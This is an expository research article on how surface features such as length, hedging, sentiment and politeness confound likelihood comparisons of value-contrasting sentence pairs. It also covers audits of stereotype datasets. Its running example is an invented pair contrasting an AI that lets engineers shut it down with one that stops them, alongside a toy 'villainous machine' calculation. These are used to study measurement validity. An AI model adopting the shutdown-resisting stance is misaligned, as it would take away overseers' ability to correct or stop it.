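# Surface-Feature Confounds in Likelihood Comparisons of Value-Contrasting Sentences

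## Comparing the probabilities of two opposed sentences

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Some researchers use those probabilities to study a model's values. They write two sentences that take opposite sides on a question, such as whether an AI system should let people switch it off, and treat the more probable sentence as a sign of the model's leaning. The method takes little computation and works on models that can't yet hold a conversation. But two opposed sentences almost never differ only in stance. One may be longer, use rarer words, or sound more polite, and these differences also affect the probability.

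### From the next token to the whole sentence

The method matters most for base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. Commercial chatbots start as base models. Developers then train them to act as assistants, a stage called post-training.

A base model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call the probability of a token given its context the fundamental unit of what such a model computes. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a sentence has three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, its probability is 0.01.

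For sentences of ordinary length these products become inconveniently tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of a sentence $s$ with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is

$$\log P(s) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, the three tokens above contribute about −2.3, −1.6 and −0.7, which add up to −4.6. Scores closer to zero mean more probable sentences. (Many papers call the same number the log-likelihood.)

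A token's log-probability is never positive because no probability exceeds one, so adding words to the end of a sentence can only lower its total log-probability or leave it unchanged. Length also affects other comparisons. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) scores one factual claim after two different prompts and takes the difference. The claim has the same length both times, but the method still divides by that length because the difference can grow with the number of tokens.

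### Why researchers score sentences instead of asking

Asking a base model what it would do may not produce an answer, because the model continues text, and a question can also be followed by a second question, the rest of a survey form, or a scene from a novel. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this the generation gap in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*. Scoring the sentences avoids this problem. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) points out that log-likelihoods remain available even when a raw model does not reliably follow a question-and-answer format.

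Two studies used workarounds that let them keep asking base models questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) added the word "Response:" after each of 550 questions on topics such as immigration, had the base model write five answers to each, and used GPT-4o to classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) offered base models two courses of action labelled A and B and recorded which letter they chose. They included a billion tokens of multiple-choice material in the models' training so that the format would be familiar. They also averaged over eight versions of each prompt, because some versions produced a strong bias towards one position. A researcher studying somebody else's base model can average over prompts but cannot change how the model was trained.

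A model's answers to questions can misrepresent what it has learned, even when it is able to answer them. Hu and Levy compared two ways of testing whether a model has learned that "are", not "is", should follow "The keys to the cabinet". One reads the probabilities of the two words at that point. The other quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to come next. Over four experiments with six models, reading the probabilities generally worked as well as asking or better, although most of the six had already had some training in following instructions. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why with a thought experiment about a model whose training data never included the word "grammatical". Such a model could have learned the structure of English perfectly well and still fail a question about whether a sentence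 is grammatical.

A question about values places the same kind of extra demand on a model. But Hu and Levy could tell which method did better because grammar has right answers, and we have no such answers to check a base model's values against. The case for scoring value sentences rests largely on the analogy with grammar, so it matters why scoring worked for grammar.

### Minimal pairs, from grammar to values

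A minimal pair is two sentences with one small difference that makes one acceptable and the other not. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a widely used test made of such pairs, gives the example "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes an item if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. GPT-2, the best model in the original study, passed 81.5 percent of them, compared with 88.6 percent for individual human judges.

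Pairing solves a problem that single sentences have. A correct sentence about an obscure mineral may well be less probable than a botched sentence about the weather, so no one can read grammaticality off a lone score. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, observe that the probabilities of two minimally different sentences are directly comparable, while a single sentence's probability first needs some kind of normalization, that is, an adjustment after the fact. (The theory behind this belongs to the account of what a sentence's probability contains.)

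However, the comparison is only as reliable as the match between the two sentences. In BLiMP, Warstadt and colleagues accept probability as a stand-in for acceptability only if the test controls for properties such as length and vocabulary. They generated their sentence pairs from templates so that both sentences have equal length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. The templates occasionally produced implausible sentences, such as one about Sam running around some glaciers, but this did not harm the comparison because both sentences in the pair were equally implausible. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) applies the same format to Romanian and also corrects its scores for length and word frequency.

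Researchers soon took the design beyond grammar. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) has 1,508 sentence pairs about social stereotypes in the United States. In each pair, one sentence is about a historically disadvantaged group, the other is about an advantaged one, and only the words for the group differ. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) illustrates it with "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". The score adds up the probabilities of the words that both sentences share, so it leaves out "women" and "men". If the stereotyped version scores higher in clearly more than half of the pairs, the researchers take that as bias. The dataset was designed for models that fill in blanks, but *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that it also suits models that predict from left to right.

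Later work turned to moral norms. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) tested whether models trained on English text encode the norms that surveys report in different countries. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024) examined the same question in monolingual and multilingual models, and found that the results depended substantially on which moral words the test used. This is an early sign of trouble, because a measurement of norms should not vary much with the tester's choice of words.

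The two sentences about Tim's cats differ by one letter, in "annoys", but sentences that disagree about a value, such as those about shutdown, rarely differ by so little. Inserting "not" seems the nearest equivalent, but it adds a token, and denials appear in different places in ordinary text than assertions do. The test's author usually writes two separate sentences instead, each expressing its side naturally. These form a stance pair, which is two sentences on the same question that take opposite sides on a value. The definition doesn't require the sentences to match in any other way.

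### A pair with invented numbers

The following stance pair concerns an AI system's attitude to shutdown. No model produced the scores; they are invented for illustration.

| | Sentence | Tokens | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | I would probably let the engineers shut me down if they asked | 12 | −36.0 |
| B | I would stop the engineers from shutting me down | 9 | −29.7 |

The probability gap of a pair is the log-probability of A minus that of B, here −36.0 − (−29.7) = −6.3. The model therefore assigns B about 540 times the probability of A (e^6.3 ≈ 540). Someone who took this raw gap at face value would conclude that the model leans towards resisting shutdown.

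However, the sentences also differ in wording. A is three tokens longer, and unlike B it includes a hedge ("probably") and a condition ("if they asked"). Those four additional words would account for the entire gap if each lowered A's log-probability by about 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of about one in five per word. The probability of "probably" is likely lower than that, because a great many words can follow "I would". The gap of −6.3 may therefore have nothing to do with shutdown, and it is compatible with a model that leans towards resisting, towards complying, or neither way. One simple adjustment, dividing each score by its number of tokens, reverses the order.

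Length and hedging are surface features, meaning properties of the wording. A surface feature is a confound when it both differs between the two sides of the pairs and affects the probability. If A and B each contained "probably", the word would lower both scores, and most of the effect would cancel. If A had an odd number of letters and B an even number, the sides would differ, but there is no reason to expect that to affect the probability. For a feature to confound a large set of pairs, the difference must also fall mostly on the same side. Some BLiMP pairs contain unequal numbers of words, because the templates treat "visit" and "drop by" as one entry each, but the longer version lands on the grammatical or the ungrammatical side more or less at random. Stance pairs may not balance out in this way. If cautious sentences tend to hedge and defiant ones tend not to, the same error will recur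 throughout the set, however many pairs it contains.

The most important features here are length, word frequency, sentiment, hedging, specificity, politeness and register. Register is the variety of language suited to a setting or group, such as legal prose, casual chat or a dialect.

### The method in current use

Researchers continue to infer models' dispositions from likelihoods. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-probabilities of 82 nouns as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words of individual achievement ranked higher in a Llama base model than in a Gemma base model, while words of love and friendship ranked higher in Gemma. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models 96 everyday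 situations with six possible replies each, and counted the reply with the highest log-likelihood per token as the model's choice.

Li and colleagues want to predict how well a base model will perform after post-training, before anyone pays for that training. Their score is the share of pairs in which the base model gives a preferred response a higher log-likelihood than a dispreferred one. The 28,683 pairs cover medical advice, law and finance, complicated instructions and creative writing. For each pair, one AI model wrote a response that met every criterion on a checklist and another of about the same length that broke a chosen few. A different model checked the results. The scores had a correlation above 0.9 with the performance of the post-trained versions on open-ended tests. They also correctly predicted that Qwen3-4B would outperform the larger Qwen2.5-7B after both were trained further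 on medical questions.

Li and colleagues first built pairs by sampling 32 responses to each medical prompt and matching the best with the worst. One Qwen3 base model picked the better response only 7 to 12 percent of the time, depending on which model had written the responses. They attributed this to violations that were too subtle and to differences in length, sentence structure and vocabulary. Subtlety alone would leave accuracy near 50 percent, so unless unusable answers counted as errors, something consistently favored the worse response, most likely the surface features. They then tried rewriting only one passage of a good response to introduce the violation, but the edits were noticeable and made the better response too easy to pick. Two base models of very different size both scored about 80 percent on these pairs.

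The correlation above 0.9 is good evidence that the method can rank models against one another, but ranking models is easier than determining one model's values. A surface feature that shifts every model's scores in the same direction can leave the ranking intact and still give a single gap, like the −6.3 above, the wrong sign. The prompts also showed the base model both responses, labelled A and B, after two worked examples, which makes the setup closer to a multiple-choice test than to scoring two sentences separately.

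## What a sentence's probability contains

Probability comparisons work for grammar because the two sentences in a good pair express the same message. Hu and colleagues formalized this idea, and the same mathematics applies to two sentences that disagree.

They begin with a simple picture of how text comes about. A speaker has a message to express and puts it into words, either correctly or with a mistake. The probability of a string of words is the sum over all the ways in which it could have arisen:

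$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\; P(g \mid m)\; P(m)$$

Here $s$ is the string, $m$ runs over possible messages, and $g$ is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 otherwise. $P(m)$ is the probability that someone expresses message $m$. $P(g \mid m)$ is the probability that they follow or break the grammar when expressing it. Hu and colleagues assume that mistakes are rare, and about equally rare for every message. $P(s \mid m, g)$ is the probability that the message comes out as $s$. They assume that each message has a single correct string, and that mistakes mostly produce a string close to it, with each further mistake multiplying the probability by a small factor.

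Hu and colleagues assume that each message has a single correct string. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" both correctly describe the same event, but their framework counts them as two messages, so a message already includes the choice of wording. They do this to keep the mathematics simple, and it does no harm in a study of grammar. It causes trouble when comparing sentences that express different values.

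### Why the message cancels in a grammar test

For a grammatical sentence $s$, almost all of the probability comes from its own message $m$, so $\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)$. For an ungrammatical sentence $s'$ that is one mistake away from $s$, $\log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + \text{constant}$, where $\epsilon$ is the rate of mistakes. Subtracting the second from the first removes $\log P(m)$ and leaves only the penalty for the mistake. If speakers made a mistake one time in a hundred, $\epsilon$ would contribute about 4.6 to the gap, however common or obscure the message was.

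This works only if both sentences convey the same message. Hu and colleagues therefore define a meaning-matched pair as one in which the first string is the grammatical realization of some message $m$, the second is ungrammatical, and someone who knew that the second contained a mistake would infer $m$ with probability close to one. A minimal pair, in their strict sense, is a meaning-matched pair with exactly one mistake.

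They use sentences about a woman called Cordelia to illustrate what happens without matching. "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", since people write about a man far more often than about a Cordelia. A model that has learned the grammatical rule could therefore still give the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because the more common message can raise the probability by more than the mistake lowers it. They also found this conflict in GPT-2, which assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

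### Three predictions about grammar

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English and two smaller models for Chinese.

If the two sentences in each pair share a message, their probabilities should be positively correlated across pairs. Hu and colleagues found a strong positive correlation in both languages. It was generally weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning. They measured this difference with a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.

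They also predicted that the probability gap would be larger the worse people found the bad sentence relative to the good one. Ratings on a seven-point scale supported this for English examples from a linguistics journal and Chinese examples from a syntax textbook. The correlation weakened for less similar pairs in English, as predicted, but not clearly in Chinese, where the dataset had only 213 items.

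The last prediction was that probability would poorly separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences once the pairs were broken up. To test this, the researchers pooled the sentences and calculated how often a randomly drawn grammatical sentence outscores a randomly drawn ungrammatical one, where guessing would give 0.5. They tried five scoring formulas, some of which adjust for length or word frequency, and the highest result was 0.75. The same models picked the grammatical sentence in about 80 percent of intact pairs. The two figures are closer than one might expect, although the datasets behind them only partly overlap. Poor separation is weak evidence for the framework by itself, because critics of probability-based tests had already cited it as evidence against those tests, and the first two predictions provide better support.

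### Splitting the gap into meaning and wording

Both sentences in a stance pair, A and B, are grammatical, but their messages differ by design, so the message probabilities do not cancel. The gap in their log probabilities is approximately $\log P(m_A) - \log P(m_B)$, a difference that grammar tests are designed to remove.

Some evidence suggests that the probabilities of two grammatical sentences reflect their content. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect grammaticality from the internal states of language models. The classifier judged grammar better than sentence probabilities did, but the probabilities were better at distinguishing grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility.

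This would be good news for anyone studying values if a message were the same thing as a meaning. It isn't, because Hu and colleagues folded the wording into the message. To get at the meaning, we have to undo that step. Let $c_A$ be the meaning of sentence A, shared by every other sentence that says the same thing. If A has only this one meaning, its probability is the probability of expressing $c_A$ in any words at all, times the probability of choosing these particular words. The same holds for B, so the gap splits in two:

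$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log \frac{P(c_A)}{P(c_B)} + \log \frac{P(A \mid c_A)}{P(B \mid c_B)}$$

The first term compares the probabilities of the two meanings. The second term, which is the confound, compares the share of each meaning's probability that falls on the particular wording chosen for the test.

The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The meaning "Paris" has a probability of 0.9, although no single wording has more than 0.5.

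In a stance pair, the same effect can reverse the result. Consider two meanings with invented probabilities:

| | Meaning A | Meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the meaning | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Number of wordings | 40 | 2 |
| Probability of each wording | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Share of the meaning on each wording | 1/40 | 1/2 |

Meaning A is four times as probable as meaning B. But any sentence that expresses B is five times as probable as any sentence that expresses A. In natural logarithms, the meaning term is +1.4, the wording term is −3.0, and the gap is −1.6. There are 80 ways to pair a wording of A with a wording of B, and all 80 give the wrong answer, so writing more pairs wouldn't help. Nor would dividing by length, if all the sentences happen to be equally long. (Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named the underlying problem: different wordings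 of one idea compete for a finite amount of probability.)

Real stances may well be this lopsided. People who favor honesty can say "Honesty is the best policy", a stock phrase that accounts for much of the probability of its meaning. No equally standard phrase defends white lies, so the probability of that stance is spread over many improvised sentences.

One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, define the probability that a model chooses an action as the total probability of all responses that express that choice. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so they sampled responses rather than listing them all. They collected 28 models' answers to 1,367 moral scenarios and used rules to assign each answer to one of two actions. *On the Context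 Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses the same definition.

Sampling is practical here because the question narrows the answers down to two actions. It's impractical for sentences that don't answer a question. Sentence A in the invented shutdown pair had a log-probability of −36, which is about one in four quadrillion. Even if a million other wordings were equally probable, a researcher would have to sample billions of texts to see the meaning once. Asking a question would narrow the possibilities, but base models don't reliably answer questions. Researchers who study base models therefore tend to compare one sentence per side, and their comparisons still include the second term.

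Researchers who compare models across languages face a related problem, because a sentence usually has several good translations. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) describes a hypothetical Spanish sentence with two valid English versions, where the choice between them decides which of two models looks better. Such effects may partly average out over many sentences. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) scored parallel texts in ten languages and found no significant correlation between total log-probability and the length of the text in characters, bytes or tokens. This is mildly encouraging, although ten languages is a small sample. Translators also have no particular reason to pick rarer words or longer phrases for one language than for another, while someone writing a stance pair may well have a reason to do so for one of the stances.

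### An additive model of the gap

Nobody can calculate the wording term directly, because that would require the full list of wordings. But it's possible to approximate it from features one can count. The working model is

$$\text{gap} = s + \sum_k b_k d_k$$

From here on, $s$ stands for the stance effect, not a string. Ideally it equals the meaning term above. The terms $d_k$ and $b_k$ describe surface feature $k$, where $d_k$ is the difference in that feature between sentence A and sentence B (for example, three more tokens) and $b_k$ is the effect of one unit of the feature on the log-probability.

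In the shutdown pair, the gap was −6.3, and the compliant sentence A had three more tokens and one more hedge than B. If each extra token changes the gap by −1.8, and a hedge changes it by a further −1.5 beyond the effect of its token, the wording accounts for −5.4 − 1.5 = −6.9. That leaves $s = +0.6$, a slight lean towards compliance. If each token changes the gap by only −1.0, the wording accounts for −4.5 and $s$ is −1.8, a lean towards resistance. The conclusion therefore depends on $b_k$, which we can't estimate from a single pair. Estimating it requires experiments that change the wording and keep the stance.

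*A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* describes an earlier model of this kind, in which the probability of a sentence is a starting probability times the exponential of a weighted sum of sentence features, divided by a constant. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and subtracting one sentence's log probability from another's cancels the constant, leaving an expression with the same form as the equation above. That model uses the weighted sum to compute probabilities, whereas a modern language model computes them in a far more complicated way and the weights $b_k$ only describe the result.

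Adding the effects together assumes that features don't interact, so that "please" has the same effect in a contract as in a text message. It also assumes that effects are linear, so that six extra tokens lower a sentence's log-probability exactly twice as much as three. This is clearly false for individual tokens, because the word "America" barely lowers the log-probability when it follows "the United States of".

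A more serious problem arises if $b_k$ depends on the stance. Suppose defiant machines mostly appear in dramatic stories, where characters rarely hedge. Then adding "probably" would lower the probability of "I would probably stop the engineers" more than that of "I would probably let the engineers shut me down". No single $b_k$ would be right for both stances, and part of the effect of hedging would end up in $s$. The effect of any relevant feature missing from the list can end up there too.

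Over a set of pairs, the average gap equals the average stance effect plus the sum of each $b_k$ times the average $d_k$. Adding pairs reduces random noise, but it doesn't shrink an average $d_k$ that is systematically nonzero.

### Features that are part of the value

For some values, removing every difference in wording would be a mistake. A constitutive feature is a surface feature that is part of the value being measured, as politeness is part of courtesy. Rewriting "Would you mind closing the window, please?" and "Close the window." to be equally polite would leave no difference in courtesy to measure. Statisticians call this kind of mistake over-control, which means removing part of the effect one is trying to estimate.

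*Back in Style* (2026), for example, describes an "anxious inquirer" used to simulate chatbot users. The character has a backstory and a low level of certainty, but its definition also specifies frequent hedges and politeness markers, many questions and an apologetic tone. Removing the hedges and apologies would remove much of what makes the character anxious.

Elsewhere it makes sense to treat style as a nuisance variable. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) collected 14,800 responses from ten models and used GPT-4o to score the values in them. It then subtracted each model's average score, because models may differ in expressive style. This suits a study of how a model's values shift when they conflict. It would be over-control in a study of which model endorses values most strongly, because subtracting the average would also remove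 real differences in overall strength.

Whether a feature is a confound or constitutive therefore depends on the value being tested. Politeness, for example, is a confound in a test of honesty but constitutive in a test of courtesy. The data can't settle this, so a researcher has to decide in advance and state the choice. In the additive model, a constitutive feature belongs in $s$, so subtracting its $b_k d_k$ removes part of the stance effect.

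Hedging is often the hardest case because it changes what a sentence commits the speaker to. Kuhn and colleagues count two sentences as having the same meaning only if each follows from the other. By that test, "I would probably let the engineers shut me down" doesn't mean the same as "I would let the engineers shut me down", because the first leaves room for refusal. Adding "if they asked" narrows the commitment further. On a strict view, both the hedge and the condition belong to the meaning term. A researcher interested in a broad class of compliant answers could instead group the hedged and unhedged versions together, which would move the hedge to the wording term. This choice changes how the gap is divided between stance and confound, but not its total size.

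### Being said often and being endorsed

Even if someone recovered the meaning term exactly, it would still measure how often a meaning appears in text, given the context. That frequency is only loosely related to what is true or what people believe. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) cites Keller and Lapata (2003), who found that, for frequent word pairs, probabilities calculated from a large web corpus had a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings of plausibility.

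One reason for the mismatch is reporting bias, the tendency of people to write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) attributes this to efficiency and cooperation in communication, since much of our knowledge of the world is shared. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example that plane crashes appear far more often in the news than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models including PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colors of objects, and concluded that very large models overcome certain types of reporting bias. But their method asks the model a question about the world, while a comparison of raw sentence probabilities does not.

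The same bias probably applies to values. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) models speakers who weigh how informative a sentence is against the effort of producing it, measured for example by its length. In that model, information makes a sentence more probable only if it adds to what has come before. People rarely say that they won't poison their dinner guests, because everyone already assumes it. Statements of a strongly held value can be rare in text for the same reason, and may appear mostly where somebody has questioned the value.

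Text also comes from many speakers who disagree. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) describes a training corpus as the output of speakers with different beliefs. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that language models learn to simulate diverse characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) discusses a closely related view, that a base model takes a weighted average over possible characters.

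An average over possible speakers can mislead. Suppose a context implies that the speaker is a villainous machine with probability 0.1 and an ordinary one with probability 0.9. The villain produces a certain sentence about resisting shutdown with probability 0.01 and never produces the compliant alternative. The ordinary machine produces the resisting sentence with probability 0.0001 and the compliant one with probability 0.0005. Overall, the resisting sentence has a probability of 0.00109 and the compliant one 0.00045. The resisting sentence is more than twice as probable, even though the ordinary machine is nine times as likely to be speaking and five times as likely to comply as to resist. If post-training then selected the ordinary machine, the original comparison would have wrongly predicted that the model favors resistance.

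Even a model's explicit endorsement of a value poorly predicts its choices. *STONIC* (2026) compared models' ratings of values in isolation with their choices when values conflict. The ratings predicted the choices in only 10 of the 35 configurations tested.

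## Audits of paired datasets: how the two sides differ in wording

In the additive model, the difference between the two sides ($d_k$) is easier to measure than its effect on the log-probability ($b_k$), because we can measure $d_k$ from the sentences alone, without a language model. Researchers call this kind of measurement an audit.

### The seven features and negation

Length is the number of tokens in a sentence. Two models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so auditors usually count words or characters instead. The sides tend to differ in length because one of them needs more explaining. Someone who says "I would tell her the truth" can stop there, while someone on the other side tends to add a reason: "I would tell her a small lie to spare her feelings." (This pair and the ones that follow are invented.)

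Word frequency is how often a word occurs in ordinary text. A common measure is the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. A word that occurs once per million words has a value of 3, and one that occurs once per thousand words has a value of 6. A sentence can be scored by the average or the lowest value of its words. Political and moral movements often coin words for what they oppose, and most of those words stay rare. In the pair "Eating meat is fine" and "Eating meat is speciesist", only the critical sentence contains a rare word.

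Sentiment is how positive or negative the wording sounds. Supporters of a policy tend to list benefits and opponents tend to list harms, as in "Immigration enriches our towns" and "Immigration strains our towns". The simplest measures count positive and negative words, but they get phrases such as "not bad" wrong. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that counts words and two-word phrases scored 0.83 for sentiment and one that uses a language model's internal states scored 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

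Hedging weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim. People hedge more when they defend a view that sounds strange or that they only partly hold, so a pair may set "Machines may be conscious" against "Machines are tools". Hedging is usually measured with a word list. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 expressions, from "might" to "are expected to", and divides the total by the length of the text. Such lists are crude. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) applied a list of emphatic words to a corpus of the investor Ray Dalio's words and flagged 547 sentences as highly certain. A language model classified 223 of them differently, including 135 as hedged. One sentence was flagged for "never" and "absolutely", though the full phrase was "never absolutely totally confident".

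Specificity is the amount of detail in a sentence, including names, numbers, and particular acts and conditions. Auditors can measure it by counting names and numbers, or by averaging published ratings of how concrete each word is. Test writers often state the good side as a principle and the bad side as a particular act, as in "I respect people's privacy" and "I would forward her emails to her boss".

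Researchers measure politeness by counting markers such as thanks, apologies, "please" and indirect requests, or by training a classifier on people's ratings. Accepting someone's authority usually comes with deference, so the two sentences in a pair about oversight may also differ in politeness, as in "Please go ahead and change my instructions" and "Leave my instructions alone".

Register is the hardest feature to quantify. A classifier trained on texts from known settings can estimate it, and contractions and average word length are rough proxies. The two sides of a dispute may differ in register because one argues mostly in campaign speeches ("Tax cuts put money back in your pocket") and the other mostly in policy papers ("Progressive taxation mitigates inequality").

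Negation belongs with these seven because it adds a word and often appears on only one side. Many moral rules are prohibitions, so a person who accepts the rule has to say "I would not read her diary", while a person who rejects it says "I would read her diary". Test authors also use negation deliberately to reverse items when they counterbalance a test. Word lists can count negations, but they have gaps here too, as the 14 words that Namjoo and colleagues count include "doesn't" but not "isn't".

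The features also overlap. In the pair about lying, the phrase "to spare her feelings" makes its sentence longer, more specific and warmer. A measured difference in length may therefore be a proxy for a difference in another feature, such as warmth.

### CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet

Researchers have scrutinized two datasets about social stereotypes more than any other paired sentences. For *CrowS-Pairs*, crowdworkers wrote a sentence about one group, then copied it and swapped in another group. Five other workers then checked each pair. A pair stayed in the dataset if at least three of the six people, counting the writer, judged that it was valid and that its sentences were minimally different. This check removed 490 of 2,000 pairs.

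Because the paired sentences differ so little, the main concern was word frequency. "John" is more common than "Shaniqua", so a sentence about John may be more probable whatever else it describes. The CrowS-Pairs score therefore covers only the shared words, each conditioned on the rest of its sentence, including the name. It estimates $P(U \mid M)$, where $U$ is the shared (unmodified) words and $M$ is the modified ones. Estimating $P(M \mid U)$ instead would compare the names directly, so their frequencies would affect the score.

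*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) departed from the rule and scored the words unique to each sentence, because of concerns about the original score's calibration. This brings back the frequency difference that the rule was meant to remove.

The rule also doesn't prevent other slips. In one of the printed examples, the first sentence is about people from "the Middle East" and the second is about people from "the Canada". Both sentences contain "the", so its probability counts towards both scores. That probability is very low before "Canada", which gives the stereotyped sentence an advantage unrelated to stereotypes.

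*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) gave its writers more freedom. Each crowdworker received a term for a group or profession and wrote a sentence with a blank, plus three ways to fill it: a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and something unrelated. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options were "soft", "determined" and "fish". In a second format, the worker wrote three whole follow-up sentences, which leaves even more room for differences in wording. The dataset has 16,995 of these triplets. Items stayed in the dataset if at least three of five validators agreed on the labels, and 83 percent passed. The CrowS-Pairs researchers later had samples of both datasets rechecked and reported that 80 percent of their own sample was valid, compared with 62 percent of StereoSet's. The gap is large, though they had an interest in the outcome.

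Nadeem and colleagues also audited their dataset, StereoSet, for sentiment. A classifier labelled 41 percent of the stereotypes as negative and 33 percent of the anti-stereotypes. They therefore added a baseline, a hypothetical model that always picks the more negative option. If we use only positive and negative labels and break ties at random, this model would choose the stereotype in 54 percent of pairs, which is the 50 percent expected by chance plus half of the eight-point difference. Real models scored higher. In the CrowS-Pairs paper's tests, BERT, an early fill-in-the-blank model, favored the stereotype in 60.8 percent of StereoSet items. If BERT favored negative wording at all, sentiment measured this coarsely could account for some of its lean toward stereotypes, but not most of it.

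The best-known audit of both datasets is *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021). *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) reports that the audit lists 22 pitfalls in three groups: conceptualization (what counts as a stereotype), operationalization (whether the sentences capture it), and basic control and consistency. Many of the pitfalls concern content. For example, a pair may contrast two groups that aren't comparable or express a "stereotype" that nobody holds.

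Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2024), in *BanStereoSet*, provide counts. They translated StereoSet items into Bangla and corrected five of the pitfalls along the way:

| Pitfall | Sentences affected |
|---|---|
| Groups or attributes that can't be compared | 58 |
| No meaningful stereotype | 47 |
| Unnatural text | 35 |
| Options that don't form a stereotype and its opposite | 15 |
| Stereotype of a broad group applied to a narrower one | 9 |

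If no sentence had two faults, 164 of the 681 items that Kamruzzaman and colleagues took from StereoSet were faulty, or about 24 percent. The 35 unnatural sentences matter most for likelihood comparisons. One item offered "turbans" and "hair" as things that Saudi Arabian people wear. People don't write that someone wears hair, so a model would give the anti-stereotype, "hair", a lower likelihood even if its training data never mentioned Saudi Arabia. They replaced "hair" with "sun hats".

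CrowS-Pairs has a related weakness. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that its anti-stereotypes usually negate a stereotype or contrast with it, which is not how people normally write against stereotypes. This unusual phrasing would lower the anti-stereotypes' probability through the wording term.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested whether repairing faulty items would bring StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs into agreement. They took the gender items from both datasets, 462 in all, and an expert marked the faults in each item without knowing which dataset it came from. They then rewrote the items so that only gender changed. For example, "Her mother was very nurturing" had been paired with "Her mother was very masculine". After the repair, it was paired with "Her father was very nurturing", and a separate pair covered "masculine". They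 scored BERT and similar models, including versions that other researchers had modified to reduce bias, and compared the models' rankings on the two datasets. The rank correlation was 0.325 with the original items and 0.447 after the repairs, a rise that could easily be noise with so few models. StereoSet is mostly about personality traits and CrowS-Pairs mostly about behavior, and when they also balanced the kinds of stereotype, the correlation rose to 0.667. Most of the disagreement seems to have come from this difference in subject matter.

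Both datasets are now mainly of historical interest. For models that can answer questions, researchers have largely moved to question-answering tests. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* describes one such test, BBQ, which gives a model an ambiguous situation and checks whether its answer relies on a stereotype. Kamruzzaman and colleagues likewise had models such as GPT-4o choose a word from a list. Neither approach is much use for base models, so researchers still test those with paired sentences, and new paired datasets can repeat the mistakes of the old ones.

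### TwinViews and the n-gram baseline

Political statements are closer to stance pairs than stereotypes are, because the two statements in a pair make different claims about the same topic. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements in their TwinViews dataset. They report instructing the model to keep the two statements as similar as possible in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction. It asks for 50 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements and a topic for each.

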